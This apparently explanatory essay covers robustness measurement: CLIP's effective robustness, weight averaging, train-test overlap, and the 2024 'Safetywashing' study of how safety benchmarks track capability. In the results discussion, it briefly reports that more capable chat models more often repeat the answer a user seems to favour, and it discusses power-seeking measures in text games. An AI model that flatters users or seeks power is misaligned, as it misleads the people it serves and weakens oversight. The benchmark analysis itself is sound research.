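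A simple method from the same year worked much better. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, fine-tuned CLIP in the usual way and then averaged the network's weights from before and after. If $\theta_0$ are the zero-shot weights and $\theta_1$ the fine-tuned ones, the new network has the weights

$$\theta = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_0 + \alpha\,\theta_1$$

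with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. They recommend 0.5 when nothing is known about the shift. The result is a single network, so it costs no more to run. These are their results for the largest CLIP model. The values of $\rho$ in the last row come from applying Andreassen's formula to the ImageNet and ImageNet-V2 scores.

| | Zero-shot | Last layer fine-tuned | All layers fine-tuned | Average of zero-shot and all layers fine-tuned |
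|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.6% | 85.2% | 86.2% | 86.8% |
| ImageNet-V2 | 70.5% | 75.8% | 76.8% | 79.5% |
| ImageNet-R | 89.0% | 85.3% | 79.8% | 89.4% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 60.9% | 58.7% | 57.9% | 64.7% |
| ObjectNet | 69.1% | 67.2% | 63.3% | 71.1% |
| ImageNet-A | 77.7% | 76.1% | 65.4% | 79.9% |
| Mean of the five shifted tests | 73.4% | 72.6% | 68.6% | 76.9% |
| $\rho$ on ImageNet-V2 | 5.8 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 1.8 |

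Fine-tuning all of CLIP's layers raised accuracy by almost 10 points on ImageNet but lowered it by 12 on ImageNet-A. Averaging the fine-tuned and zero-shot weights produced a network that beats both original models on every test in the table. On ImageNet-V2, however, the averaged network keeps only about a third of the zero-shot model's effective robustness. Most of its advantage over zero-shot CLIP on that test comes from higher general accuracy.

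Averaging the weights of the zero-shot and fine-tuned versions of CLIP works surprisingly well, since averaging two networks trained separately from random weights usually gives one that is no more accurate than chance. Fine-tuning apparently changes CLIP so little that networks with weights between those of the two versions also work well. Wortsman and colleagues offer a fuller explanation only for fine-tuning the last layer, where averaging the weights is the same as averaging the two versions' outputs. The zero-shot version is more confident on shifted pictures and the fine-tuned version on ImageNet photos, so the version better suited to a picture tends to determine the combined prediction.

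Fine-tuning choices also affect robustness. In one comparison, two learning rates (the size of each training step) gave ImageNet accuracies within 0.3 points of each other but accuracies under distribution shift up to 8 points apart. A developer who checked only ImageNet accuracy would miss this difference. Results also conflict on which layers to fine-tune. In Wortsman and colleagues' table, changing only the last layer preserves more accuracy under distribution shift than changing all of them. *On the Robustness Tradeoff in Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports the opposite for networks fine-tuned on photos, drawings and other styles of picture, with robustness of 61% for the last layer alone and 73% for all layers.

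### Whether the tests are still shifted for web-trained models

Shi and colleagues acknowledged that these tests may no longer be a distribution shift for models trained on very large web collections, which contain many sketches, paintings and toys, and perhaps some of the test pictures. CLIP may therefore do well on ImageNet-Sketch because it was trained on similar images, as a ResNet does well on photos after training on photos.

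Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) looked for such overlap in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* They found that LAION-400M contained near-duplicates of 3.1% of the ImageNet-Sketch images, compared with only 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. A CLIP model trained on LAION was also more accurate on sketches that resembled its training data. It correctly classified about 35% of those with no close match and up to 69% of those with a duplicate.

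This correlation doesn't establish a cause, since unusual sketches may simply be harder. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed training pictures that were too similar to the test pictures and trained CLIP again from scratch. They started with 200 million LAION pictures and added ImageNet's training photos. For each test picture, they found the most similar ImageNet photo and deleted every LAION picture that was even more similar, as measured by another CLIP model's image encoder. After this, no test picture had a closer match in the training data than it had in ImageNet.

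| Pictures removed | Number removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% | 23.3% |
| Close to ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% | 22.7% |
| Close to ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% | 23.4% |
| Close to any of six test sets | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% | 22.2% |

An ordinary ImageNet classifier with 68.3% accuracy would get about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The full CLIP model scores about 36 points higher, and removing the pictures closest to the test set from its training data reduced that lead by only about 5 points. Near-copies of the test pictures therefore explain a small part of CLIP's advantage.

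The experiment does not rule out a broader version of the objection. If the test contains a sketch of a dog, the filter removes very similar dog sketches but leaves many others, such as sketches of cats and chairs. CLIP can still learn from these what sketches in general look like, which a network trained on ImageNet has little chance to do. Mayilvahanan and colleagues acknowledge this. To test CLIP on a kind of picture it had never seen, they would have had to remove every sketch, and they saw no clear way to decide whether a tattoo or a small drawing on a mug counts as one.

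*In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) comes closer to such a test. Its training sets mix natural LAION pictures with up to 16 million renditions in different proportions. In one experiment, the number of natural pictures stayed fixed while the number of renditions grew. Adding a few renditions improved scores on rendition tests more than adding many more natural pictures did. Natural pictures still helped, because models trained on more of them needed far fewer renditions to reach the same score. CLIP's success with artwork therefore seems to depend on having some artwork in its training data.

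CLIP's poor performance on handwritten digits fits this account. OpenAI reports that zero-shot CLIP reads printed text in pictures fairly well but recognises only 88% of the handwritten digits in MNIST, a test on which people get 99.75%. OpenAI gives this as an example of poor performance on images that the pretraining data don't cover.

Training data may also explain robustness on ImageNet-C, since people post blurred, dark and heavily compressed photos. But having such pictures in the training data doesn't seem to be enough. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP was generally no more robust than comparable standard models except on natural shifts. CLIP's scores on artwork and unusual photos therefore shouldn't be taken as evidence of how well it handles damaged images or attacks.

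Whether ImageNet-R still counts as a shifted test depends on why it is being used. Testing CLIP on it is little help in judging whether a network can handle an unfamiliar kind of picture. But a company whose product has to recognise objects in drawings can still use the score, because its customers don't care whether the network has seen drawings before.

By 2021, models trained on broad data had already made much of the possible improvement on some of these tests. Wortsman and colleagues' averaged network scored 79.9% on ImageNet-A, about 10 points below estimated human accuracy. It scored 89.4% on ImageNet-R but only 64.7% on ImageNet-Sketch. Its accuracy was still 7.3 points lower on ImageNet-V2 than on ImageNet, while human accuracy fell by less than one point in Shankar and colleagues' study.

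### Broader data also bring general capability

Training on broad data is the strongest known way to get above the trend on several natural shifts at once. Other methods work on particular tests. For example, DeepAugment with AugMix helps on ImageNet-R. Taori and colleagues found that a network trained against attacks and designed to filter noise out of its internal signals had a $\rho$ of 22.7 points on the same test. It was also 5.7 points more accurate there than the network without these changes.

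The data that make CLIP robust also make it generally more capable. When OpenAI fitted simple classifiers to the output of CLIP's image encoder, they did better than the best public ImageNet model on 20 of 26 datasets other than ImageNet. CLIP can also recognise places, actions in videos and printed words without training for those tasks, while a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet can only choose among 1,000 categories.

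CLIP has learned about more kinds of pictures than the ResNet-101, but their shared ImageNet accuracy of 76.2% reflects almost none of this. Effective robustness corrects only for ImageNet accuracy, so the whole difference between their scores on the shifted datasets counts as robustness, including the part that comes from CLIP's broader learning. A model can therefore be far above the line because it is more capable than its ImageNet score suggests, and being above the line isn't enough to show that the model is safer.

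The capability is also uneven in ways that matter for safety. OpenAI found that zero-shot CLIP was only slightly better than random guessing at judging the distance to the nearest car in a photo. A developer choosing a network for a vehicle could not learn this from CLIP's scores on sketches and paintings.

Weight averaging is a more plausible example of a gain in robustness itself. The averaged network has the same design and training data as the network fine-tuned on all layers, but it scores 0.6 points higher on ImageNet and 8.3 points higher on average across the shifted tests. General improvement is therefore unlikely to explain most of the gain. The method still depends on broad pretraining, because the robustness it restores comes from the zero-shot network. To claim a robustness gain for a new model, a developer can similarly compare it with a model that has equally broad training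 data and similar scores on other tasks.

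## How the 2024 safetywashing study tested safety benchmarks

A language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, may do better on a safety benchmark because its developers fixed a safety problem, or only because it has become better at answering questions in general. Claims that an image classifier has become more robust raise the same difficulty. In 2024, researchers at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and several universities measured how closely a range of safety benchmarks tracks general capability. They presented the results in the paper "Safetywashing" at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference.

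### Origin of the term

Scholl (2022) proposed the word "safetywashing" two years before the study, in a short post of the same name on the forum LessWrong. The word is modeled on greenwashing, where companies present themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. Scholl gives the example of the oil company Chevron, which reportedly spends little on a two-acre butterfly preserve in California and many millions on television advertisements about it. Scholl expected something similar in AI, because more people gain by making their projects look like safety work as that work attracts more money and attention. One new company was training models to operate every piece of software in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

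Scholl may not have been the first to use the term. A reader replied that people working on AI ethics already knew it in 2018, and Scholl answered that a search before writing had turned up little.

A January 2023 post, *beware safety washing*, defines the term more fully as misleading people into thinking that a product is safe, or that safety is a high priority for a company, when it isn't. For instance, a company might set up a safety team and feature it in the press but give it little power. One reader objected that the term could become a "bludgeon" against people with a different view of safety. Anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, the reader argued, but nobody agrees on how to tell whether a company is going about AI safety correctly.

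Dan Hendrycks, who had helped create ImageNet-C and ImageNet-A, also commented on Scholl's post. He recommended a questionnaire in which researchers explain how their paper reduces the risk of catastrophe. Another reader predicted that people would answer with whatever sounded good. Hendrycks later contributed the idea for the 2024 study, which relies on measurement instead of a questionnaire.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart et al., 2024) defines its title term as presenting capability gains as advances in safety. If a larger model gets a higher truthfulness score only because it knows more, a company that presents the score as a safety improvement is safetywashing, even if it honestly believes the claim. Ren, Basart and colleagues count a technique as safety research only if it improves a model's safety properties more than its other properties, which they call differential safety progress.

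### One number for general capability

To measure general capability, which this definition requires, Ren and colleagues ran each model on 12 general benchmarks, including MMLU (school and university subjects), MATH and GSM8K (mathematics), MedQA (medical exam questions) and several tests of everyday reasoning. They put the results in a table $B$, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and standardised each column by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. A standardised score of 1 means one standard deviation above the average model, whatever the benchmark's original scale.

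The next step is principal component analysis. Imagine each model as a point in a space with 12 axes, one for each benchmark. A model that does well on one test usually does well on the others, so the points form a long, thin cloud, somewhat like a cigar. The first principal component is the direction in which the cloud is longest. It consists of one weight $v_j$ for each benchmark, and the capabilities score of model $i$ is its position along that direction:

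$$\text{capabilities score}_i = \sum_{j} v_j B_{ij}, \qquad \sum_j v_j^2 = 1$$

These weights give the models' scores the largest variance of any weights whose squares add up to 1, so they separate the models as much as a single number can.

Take four invented models and three invented benchmarks:

| | Knowledge | Maths | Reading | Standardised scores | Capabilities score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
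| Model A | 36% | 13% | 63% | −1.4, −1.4, −1.4 | −2.42 |
| Model B | 48% | 19% | 69% | −0.2, −0.2, −0.2 | −0.35 |
| Model C | 52% | 21% | 77% | 0.2, 0.2, 1.4 | 0.95 |
| Model D | 64% | 27% | 71% | 1.4, 1.4, 0.2 | 1.81 |

Knowledge has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 10 points, so model A's 36% becomes −1.4. After standardising, the knowledge and maths columns are identical, and their correlation is 1. Reading has a correlation of 0.64 with each of them. The weights solve $Cv = \lambda v$, where $C$ is the table of correlations between benchmarks and $\lambda$ is the largest number for which a solution exists:

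$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0.64\\ 1 & 1 & 0.64\\ 0.64 & 0.64 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad v = (0.609,\ 0.609,\ 0.508), \qquad \lambda = 2.53$$

Reading gets a lower weight because it correlates less with the other two benchmarks. Model C's score is 0.609 × 0.2 + 0.609 × 0.2 + 0.508 × 1.4 = 0.95. The share of the variance that a model's score accounts for is $\lambda$ divided by the number of benchmarks, here 2.53/3, or 84%.

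Ren and colleagues calculate their weights from rank correlations, which limit the influence of any single unusual model. The procedure is otherwise the same.

A plain average of the standardised scores would do almost as well in this example, accounting for 84.0% of the variance instead of 84.5%. A reader asked about this under *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the team's online summary of the study. One of the researchers replied that weighting the benchmarks by how well they separate the models is more principled, but an average would probably lead to very similar conclusions.

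### Correlating capability with safety

Ren and colleagues then ran the same models on each safety benchmark and calculated Spearman's rank correlation between the safety scores and the capabilities scores. They call this the capabilities correlation. Spearman's measure uses only the order of the models. If no two models tie, it is

$$r = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Suppose models A to D score 41%, 45%, 58% and 52% on a truthfulness test. Their ranks are 1, 2, 4 and 3 on truthfulness and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on capability. Two models are out of place by one rank each, so $r = 1 - (6 \times 2)/(4 \times 15) = 0.8$. Ren and colleagues write this as 80%. If the same models resisted flattering the user 70%, 62%, 66% and 50% of the time, the ranks would be 4, 2, 3 and 1, and the correlation would be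 −80%.

The researchers rescored some benchmarks so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For a test of attacks, they counted the attacks that failed. A positive correlation between capability and a benchmark score therefore means that more capable models look safer, and a negative correlation means that they look less safe.

A rank correlation does not measure how much a score changes. If the truthfulness scores had been 50.1%, 50.2%, 50.4% and 50.3%, the correlation would still be 80%, but the gain would be too small for a company to advertise. Ren and colleagues therefore consider a benchmark most useful for safetywashing when its scores correlate highly with capability and also rise steeply with it. However, they report the slope for only a few benchmarks and base their conclusions mainly on the correlations.

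They also calculated a compute correlation, which replaces the capabilities score with the amount of arithmetic used in training. Where a developer had not published this figure, they estimated it as

$$\text{training operations} \approx 6 \times \text{parameters} \times \text{training tokens}$$

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and pieces of words in its training text. Training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens would take about 8.4 × 10²² operations. The check against training compute doesn't depend on which 12 benchmarks the team chose. Among base models, training compute still agrees closely with the capabilities score, with a rank correlation of 96.5%.

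### The models and the yardsticks

Ren and colleagues analysed 27 base models, which have learned only to continue text, separately from 26 chat models, which were trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. They did this because the extra training might change how safety relates to capability. Nearly all the models belong to well-known open families such as Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Falcon, and the largest has 180 billion parameters. They left closed models out of the main analysis for technical reasons. When they added OpenAI's GPT-4o to a slightly reduced version of the test, it scored clearly above all the open models.

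The capabilities score accounts for 70.8% of the variance in general benchmark results among chat models and 78.3% among base models. Chat models' scores range from −7.56 for the smallest Qwen to 4.85 for the largest Mixtral. The score captures more than size, since Llama-3 8B scores 1.10 and Llama-2 70B, an older model with almost nine times as many parameters, scores only 1.21.

Ren and colleagues treat a capabilities correlation below 40% as low but set no exact cutoff for a high one. Two other correlations are useful for comparison. Among chat models, the general benchmarks correlate with each other at 67.5% on average. American students' maths scores on the SAT and the ACT, two college admission tests meant to measure much the same thing, correlate at 81.5%. A safety benchmark with a capabilities correlation in this range is about as closely tied to general capability as one general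 benchmark is to another.

### Results for chat models

| What the benchmark is meant to test | Benchmark | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| Answers that people prefer | Chatbot Arena | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| Moral knowledge | ETHICS | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83.1% |
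| Supervising very capable AI | GPQA | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Supervising very capable AI | QuALITY | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| Social bias | BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| Social bias | CrowS-Pairs | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| Discrimination in decisions | Discrim-Eval | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| Harmful choices in text games | MACHIAVELLI | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Not telling users what they want to hear | Sycophancy test | −66.8% | −66.8% |
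| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP, biology | −87.5% | −91.1% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for chemical weapons | WMDP, chemistry | −81.1% | −83.0% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for cyberattacks | WMDP, cybersecurity | −86.0% | −85.7% |

In MT-Bench, a language model grades the tested model's answers in 80 multi-turn conversations. In Chatbot Arena, users see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the one they prefer. Researchers often use both as tests of alignment, meaning how well a model does what people want. But people want correct and competent answers, so a more capable model will usually score higher. Some of the best base models also did better on MT-Bench than many chat models, which suggests that the benchmark doesn't mainly measure something that chat training adds.

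TruthfulQA has 817 questions designed to elicit popular false beliefs. The 81.2% correlation with capability in the table is for the multiple-choice version. When models wrote their own answers, the correlation was 32.8% for truthfulness alone, because a model can be truthful by saying "I have no comment". It rose to 72.9% when answers also had to be informative, so much of the written version's correlation with capability seems to come from that requirement.

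GPQA tests knowledge with biology, physics and chemistry questions that are hard even for graduates, and QuALITY tests reading with questions about long passages. Both are used in research on scalable oversight, which looks for ways people could supervise AI systems that know more than they do. The high correlations are unsurprising because each benchmark only counts a model's correct answers. An oversight experiment would need to measure whether people get reliable answers from a model that knows more than they do, which accuracy alone can't show. Ren and colleagues object when researchers present higher accuracy on these benchmarks as progress in oversight.

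WMDP asks about knowledge that could help someone build weapons or attack computers, and the study counts each correct answer against the model. This scoring largely explains the results, because more capable models know more about nearly everything, including these subjects, and so tend to score worse. Ren and colleagues regard WMDP as a good target for safety research because a developer can improve the score only by suppressing the knowledge it tests.

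ETHICS checks whether a model recognises ordinary moral considerations, and more capable models do this better. The sycophancy test checks whether a model repeats the answer a user seems to favour, and more capable models do this more often. Ren and colleagues suggest that tests of moral knowledge may track capability while tests of behaviour may not, but they warn against relying on this distinction without measuring each test's correlation with capability. Their HaluEval results support the warning. HaluEval tests whether a model can recognise invented statements, and few people would have predicted from the descriptions that its capabilities correlation is 89.2% for dialogues but 18.4% for answers to questions.

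The bias results are similarly mixed. Some BBQ questions are ambiguous, meaning they don't give enough information to choose between two people, while clarified versions do. More capable chat models did slightly worse on the ambiguous questions. On the clarified ones, scores had a 76.8% correlation with capability, about what we would expect from a reading test. BBQ includes the clarified questions as a comparison, but Google DeepMind's report on its Gemma models listed the clarified score as a safety result. Ren and colleagues give this as an example of how a benchmark can lead to safetywashing even when its makers explain how to use it.

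The study includes AdvGLUE, a language benchmark that resembles ImageNet-C in some ways. It takes questions from GLUE, an older reading benchmark, and adds typos, replaced words and paraphrases. Its capabilities correlation is 65.5%, compared with 61.7% for the original questions. These changes made the questions harder but did not make the benchmark more distinct from general capability. In contrast, more capable models were not more resistant to prompts designed to draw out harmful answers.

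Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined largely track general capability and training compute. They don't show how they counted. The main text gives 26 principal results, including some for image classifiers on ImageNet-A and under gradient-based attacks, and 12 of these are above 40%. If the three parts of WMDP count as one benchmark, the count is 12 of 24. "Around half" is therefore a fair summary of the benchmarks they examined, but they did not choose these at random from all safety benchmarks.

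As a broader lesson for how researchers choose problems, Ren and colleagues say that plausible arguments predict the correlations poorly. For most areas, they list opposing arguments that sound about equally convincing. For instance, larger models may absorb more bias from their training text, or they may understand bias well enough to avoid it when asked. Ren and colleagues didn't collect anyone's predictions in advance and score them, so they have illustrated the weakness of such arguments more than tested it.

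### Calibration and the Brier score

The study's analysis of calibration shows how capability can affect a safety score. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right, so about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence should be correct. Calibration matters for safety because users need to know when to distrust a model.

A common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and what actually happened, which counts as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower is better. Consider all the answers that a model gives with confidence $c$, and let $p$ be the share of them that are correct. The squared difference is $(1-c)^2$ for the correct ones and $c^2$ for the wrong ones, so the average is

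$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = \underbrace{(p-c)^2}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{refinement}}$$

The calibration error is zero when confidence equals accuracy. The refinement term doesn't contain the confidence at all. It is largest when the model is right half the time and shrinks to zero as accuracy approaches 100%. (The study's Brier score averages over every possible answer to a question, but the split is easiest to see for the chosen answer.)

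Two invented models show the effect:

| | Confidence | Accuracy | Calibration error | Refinement | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Model F | 99% | 90% | 0.0081 | 0.09 | 0.0981 |

Model E is perfectly calibrated, while Model F is overconfident and makes ten times as many mistakes as its confidence implies. F still has a much better Brier score because it is more accurate.

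The same thing happens with real models. Ren and colleagues compared the Brier score with the root mean square calibration error, which is the square root of the Brier score's calibration term and leaves out the refinement term. They reversed both scores so that higher is better, then correlated each with accuracy on the same questions.

| | Correlation of Brier score with accuracy | Correlation of calibration error with accuracy |
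|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers on ImageNet | 98.5% | 15.2% |
| Chat models on MMLU | 95.5% | 20.1% |
| Base models on MMLU | 98.6% | 2.5% |

A developer who reports a better Brier score for a new model has mostly reported better accuracy. The Brier score can still be useful for comparing calibration methods on one model, where accuracy stays about the same.

Calibration error leaves out the Brier score's refinement term, but it can still correlate with accuracy. For chat models, the correlation was 38.6% on MedQA and 47.9% on PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning. The PIQA figure is above the study's limit for a low correlation, but both are far below the Brier score's correlations with accuracy, which were 83.4% on MedQA and 99.2% on PIQA.

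Temperature tuning can improve calibration but not accuracy, because it rescales a model's confidence without changing which answer the model ranks first. In the conference version of the study, Ren and colleagues report that it reduced the average calibration error of chat models from 39% to 18%, and that the reduction was about the same for weak and strong models.

### Where safetywashing comes from and how to avoid it

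Ren and colleagues describe three ways capability work can be labeled as safety work. People tend to treat research from a safety team or a well-known safety researcher as safety research, whatever it contains. Companies under pressure from the public or regulators can present benchmark scores that were going to rise anyway as safety progress. And researchers who want grants for safety work have a reason to describe their projects that way. All three are plausible, but the study has no data on how often they occur.

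Ren and colleagues recommend that anyone introducing a safety benchmark report its capabilities correlation. They also recommend that designers look for safety properties that don't simply improve with capability. For example, if a truthfulness test mixes accuracy, honesty and calibration, designers could build one that measures only honesty. In their view, developers should claim that a model is safer only if they have made differential progress, and should recheck the correlations as training methods change. According to *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, TruthfulQA seemed less closely tied to scale among weaker models than it was by 2024.

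Another option would be to keep the existing benchmarks and agree on rules for using them, such as comparing only versions of the same model or correcting for accuracy. Ren and colleagues doubt that such rules would last. They note that later research on corruption robustness drifted from relative mCE towards uncorrected measures, and they cite the CLIP paper as an example. The drift is real, but CLIP isn't an ideal example because much of the research on it uses effective robustness. Ren and colleagues prefer measures with the correction built in, such as calibration error.

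These recommendations apply to benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, which the team's summary calls "hill-climbing" benchmarks. Diagnostic benchmarks test whether models have reached some level of ability. For example, a government might want to know whether a new model can help someone make a biological weapon, and a test for this is valuable even if its scores correlate closely with capability. Some benchmarks can serve both purposes. WMDP can be used to detect dangerous knowledge in a model and to measure how well a developer has removed it.

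### Differences between the two versions

The study exists as a preprint, the source of most of the figures above, and as a shorter conference paper. They use the same basic method with somewhat different data:

| | Preprint | Conference paper |
|---|---|---|
| General benchmarks | 12 | 14 |
| Chat models | 26 | 22 |
| Base models | 27 | 24 |
| Variance explained, chat models | 70.8% | 71% |
| Variance explained, base models | 78.3% | 72% |
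| ETHICS | 82.2% | 80% |
| TruthfulQA | 81.2% | 83% |
| Sycophancy test | −66.8% | −73% |
| BBQ Ambiguous | −37.3% | 29% |
| MACHIAVELLI, power-seeking | −46.1% | 46% |

The conference paper lists GPQA as one of its two extra general benchmarks, while the preprint treats it as a safety benchmark. Reclassifying it is reasonable because it tests science knowledge, but the change shows that the proportion of safety benchmarks that track capability depends partly on which benchmarks researchers classify as safety benchmarks.

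The conference paper adds two checks on how the choice of general benchmarks affects the results. In one, Ren and colleagues removed each general benchmark in turn and recalculated the capabilities scores, and no single benchmark had a large effect. In the other, they calculated separate scores for knowledge, mathematics and common sense. TruthfulQA's correlation was 86.0% with knowledge but 61.1% with mathematics, and ETHICS showed a similar gap. The sycophancy test correlated negatively with all three. The choice of general benchmarks therefore affects the size of the correlations but didn't reverse any of the strong ones.

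The advice differs as well. In the conference paper, Ren and colleagues recommend working on benchmarks with a low capabilities correlation and developing safety methods that raise it. These two aims apply at different stages. A low correlation suggests that greater capability won't solve the problem by itself, which they take as a reason to work on it. A successful training method would then make safety improve with capability, which would raise the correlation. For example, they credit training on human feedback with linking lower toxicity to scale. A high correlation can therefore be a sign that earlier safety research succeeded, as they also acknowledge in the preprint.

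The reversed results for MACHIAVELLI are harder to explain. The conference paper gives correlations of 46%, 48% and 55% for its three measures of power-seeking and harm, and concludes that power-seeking decreases as models become more capable. The preprint gives −46.1%, −49.9% and about −53% for the same measures, which implies the opposite. Adding four chat models could hardly have reversed all three correlations while leaving their sizes almost unchanged. It is more likely that the scoring direction changed, although both versions state that higher scores mean safer models. Until someone recalculates the results, neither version is good evidence about whether more capable models seek more power.

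## What the correlations show for image robustness

Ren and colleagues also applied their method to image classifiers. Accuracy on ImageNet-A had a capabilities correlation of 97.9%, higher than any safety benchmark for language models in the study. Accuracy under a gradient-based attack with the usual limit of 8/255 had a capabilities correlation of −41.8%. They conclude that ImageNet-A may once have measured something distinct but now mostly measures overall performance, and that resistance to attacks is a separate property.

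"Capability" has a narrower meaning here than in the rest of the study. The capabilities score for language models combines 12 benchmarks, but for image classifiers it is accuracy on ImageNet alone, with no check against training compute. ImageNet-A takes its categories from ImageNet, so the 97.9% is the familiar relation between accuracy on shifted and ordinary images, calculated from ranks. The nearest equivalent for language models would be the correlation between scores on AdvGLUE, the reading test with added typos and paraphrases, and scores on the original GLUE questions. We can't tell from this figure whether ImageNet-A scores correlate with wider abilities, such as reading printed words or judging distances.

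### How filtering bends the ImageNet-A scores

Taori and colleagues found a sharp bend in the relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy on ImageNet-A. Models score close to chance on ImageNet-A (0.5% with 200 categories) until their ordinary accuracy reaches that of a ResNet-50. Beyond that point, ImageNet-A accuracy rises by at least 8 points for each extra point of ordinary accuracy.

The filter explains this shape. It kept only photos that two ResNet-50 networks got wrong, and classifiers tend to fail on the same photos, so a weaker network gets almost none of them right. Suppose, as a simplification, that every classifier gets right all the photos that a weaker one does. If the filtering network is right on a share $a_0$ of the candidate photos and a better network on a share $a$, then the better network's accuracy on the photos that remain is

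$$\frac{a - a_0}{1 - a_0}$$

If $a_0$ is 90%, a network with 91% accuracy on the unfiltered set scores 10% on the filtered set, and one with 95% accuracy scores 50%. Each extra point of accuracy adds ten points to the filtered score, because the filter has removed the 90% of photos on which the two networks agree. The real filter was stricter and real classifiers are not perfectly ordered, but the formula gives the right shape and roughly the right slope.

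The figure of 8 points also depends on how ordinary accuracy is measured. Taori and colleagues measured it on ImageNet photos from the same 200 categories, where most networks already score above 90% and have little room to improve. The table below shows a gentler rise when ordinary accuracy is measured on all 1,000 categories. The ImageNet-A scores of the first six networks come from Hendrycks and colleagues, and both scores for the newer EfficientNet-B7 come from *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021).

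| | ImageNet (1,000 categories) | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 1.77% |
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 1.15% |
| VGG-19 | 72.4% | 2.11% |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.4% | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.1% | 2.17% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 77.1% | 4.81% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4% | 38.09% |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, ImageNet accuracy rises by almost 20 points, but ImageNet-A accuracy rises by less than half a point. From ResNet-50 to EfficientNet-B7, ImageNet accuracy rises by 8.3 points and ImageNet-A accuracy rises by 36 points, a little over four times as much.

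A rank correlation does not show this, because it uses only the order of the scores. The two columns put the seven networks in the same order, except that AlexNet and ResNet-18 swap places. The rank correlation is therefore $1 - (6 \times 2)/(7 \times 48) = 0.96$, close to the study's 97.9%. A straight line through the same scores accounts for only 38% of the variation in ImageNet-A accuracy. In the ranking, the difference of one photo out of 7,500 between DenseNet-121 and ResNet-50 counts as much as the 33-point difference between ResNeXt-50 and EfficientNet-B7.

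Rank correlation is a reasonable choice for a curved relation if the question is only whether more accurate networks do better. But the curve's slope also matters for safetywashing, which Ren and colleagues say is easiest when a benchmark has both a high correlation and a steep slope. Where the curve is flat, a developer with a more accurate network has no robustness gain to advertise, but where it is steep, a gain of 8 points in ordinary accuracy comes with a gain of 36 points on a test of "natural adversarial examples".

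The bend also explains why ImageNet-A looked more distinctive when it was new. Most networks then were on the flat part, and newer designs quickly moved up the steep part. Taori and colleagues note that the same thing happened with Swag, a test of everyday reasoning whose makers also filtered out questions that existing models could answer. When Swag appeared, the best language model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later a new model, BERT, scored 86%.

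Ren and colleagues also found a high correlation (81.5%) for ANLI, a set of language questions that people wrote to fool BERT and similar models. They suggest that fixed adversarial tests are more open to safetywashing than attacks computed separately for each model. This fits the image results, but it can't be the whole explanation for language models. The study's three sets of jailbreaks (prompts meant to draw out harmful answers) were also fixed in advance and aimed at other models, yet their correlations are between −28.4% and −42.8%.

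### What else makes ImageNet-A hard

The photos are difficult for reasons beyond the filter. Li and colleagues noticed that objects in ImageNet-A tend to be smaller than in ImageNet, and the backgrounds more cluttered or unusual, like a stingray lying on a shore. They took 100 of the photos and mapped which parts of each most influenced a ResNeXt-50's prediction. In about 70% of the photos the model got wrong, those parts did not overlap with the object.

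They then used an object detector, a program that locates objects in a picture, to propose 20 regions in each photo. EfficientNet-B7 classified these regions instead of the whole photo, and its most confident prediction was used as the answer. Its accuracy on ImageNet-A rose from 38.1% to 45.7%, although the classifier had not changed. A network's ImageNet-A score can therefore improve for a specific reason, in this case because a separate program located the object first. However, the detector needed about 110,000 extra training photos with boxes drawn around objects.

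A correlation of 97.9% allows such exceptions. One network out of 63 can be 29 places out of order and the correlation will still be 97.9%, provided the others are in perfect order. CLIP is a likely exception, since it did far better on ImageNet-A than a ResNet-101 with the same ImageNet accuracy.

### Two lists of networks with one network in common

The two image correlations come from different networks as well as different tests. The appendix lists 63 entries for ImageNet-A. Of these, 43 are relatively recent designs (21 versions of ConvNeXt and 22 vision transformers), ten are older networks with ordinary training, and ten are ResNet-50s trained with some form of data augmentation, such as AugMix. At least 18 of the 63 were trained on more than the standard ImageNet photos.

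For the attack, the appendix lists 64 networks, 63 of which had trained against attacks. The other, an ordinary ResNet-50, is the only network in both lists. The attack list is also much less varied than its length suggests, because 52 of the 64 entries are ResNet-18, ResNet-50 or one of two wider versions of ResNet-50, each repeated many times with different limits on the attacks used in training.

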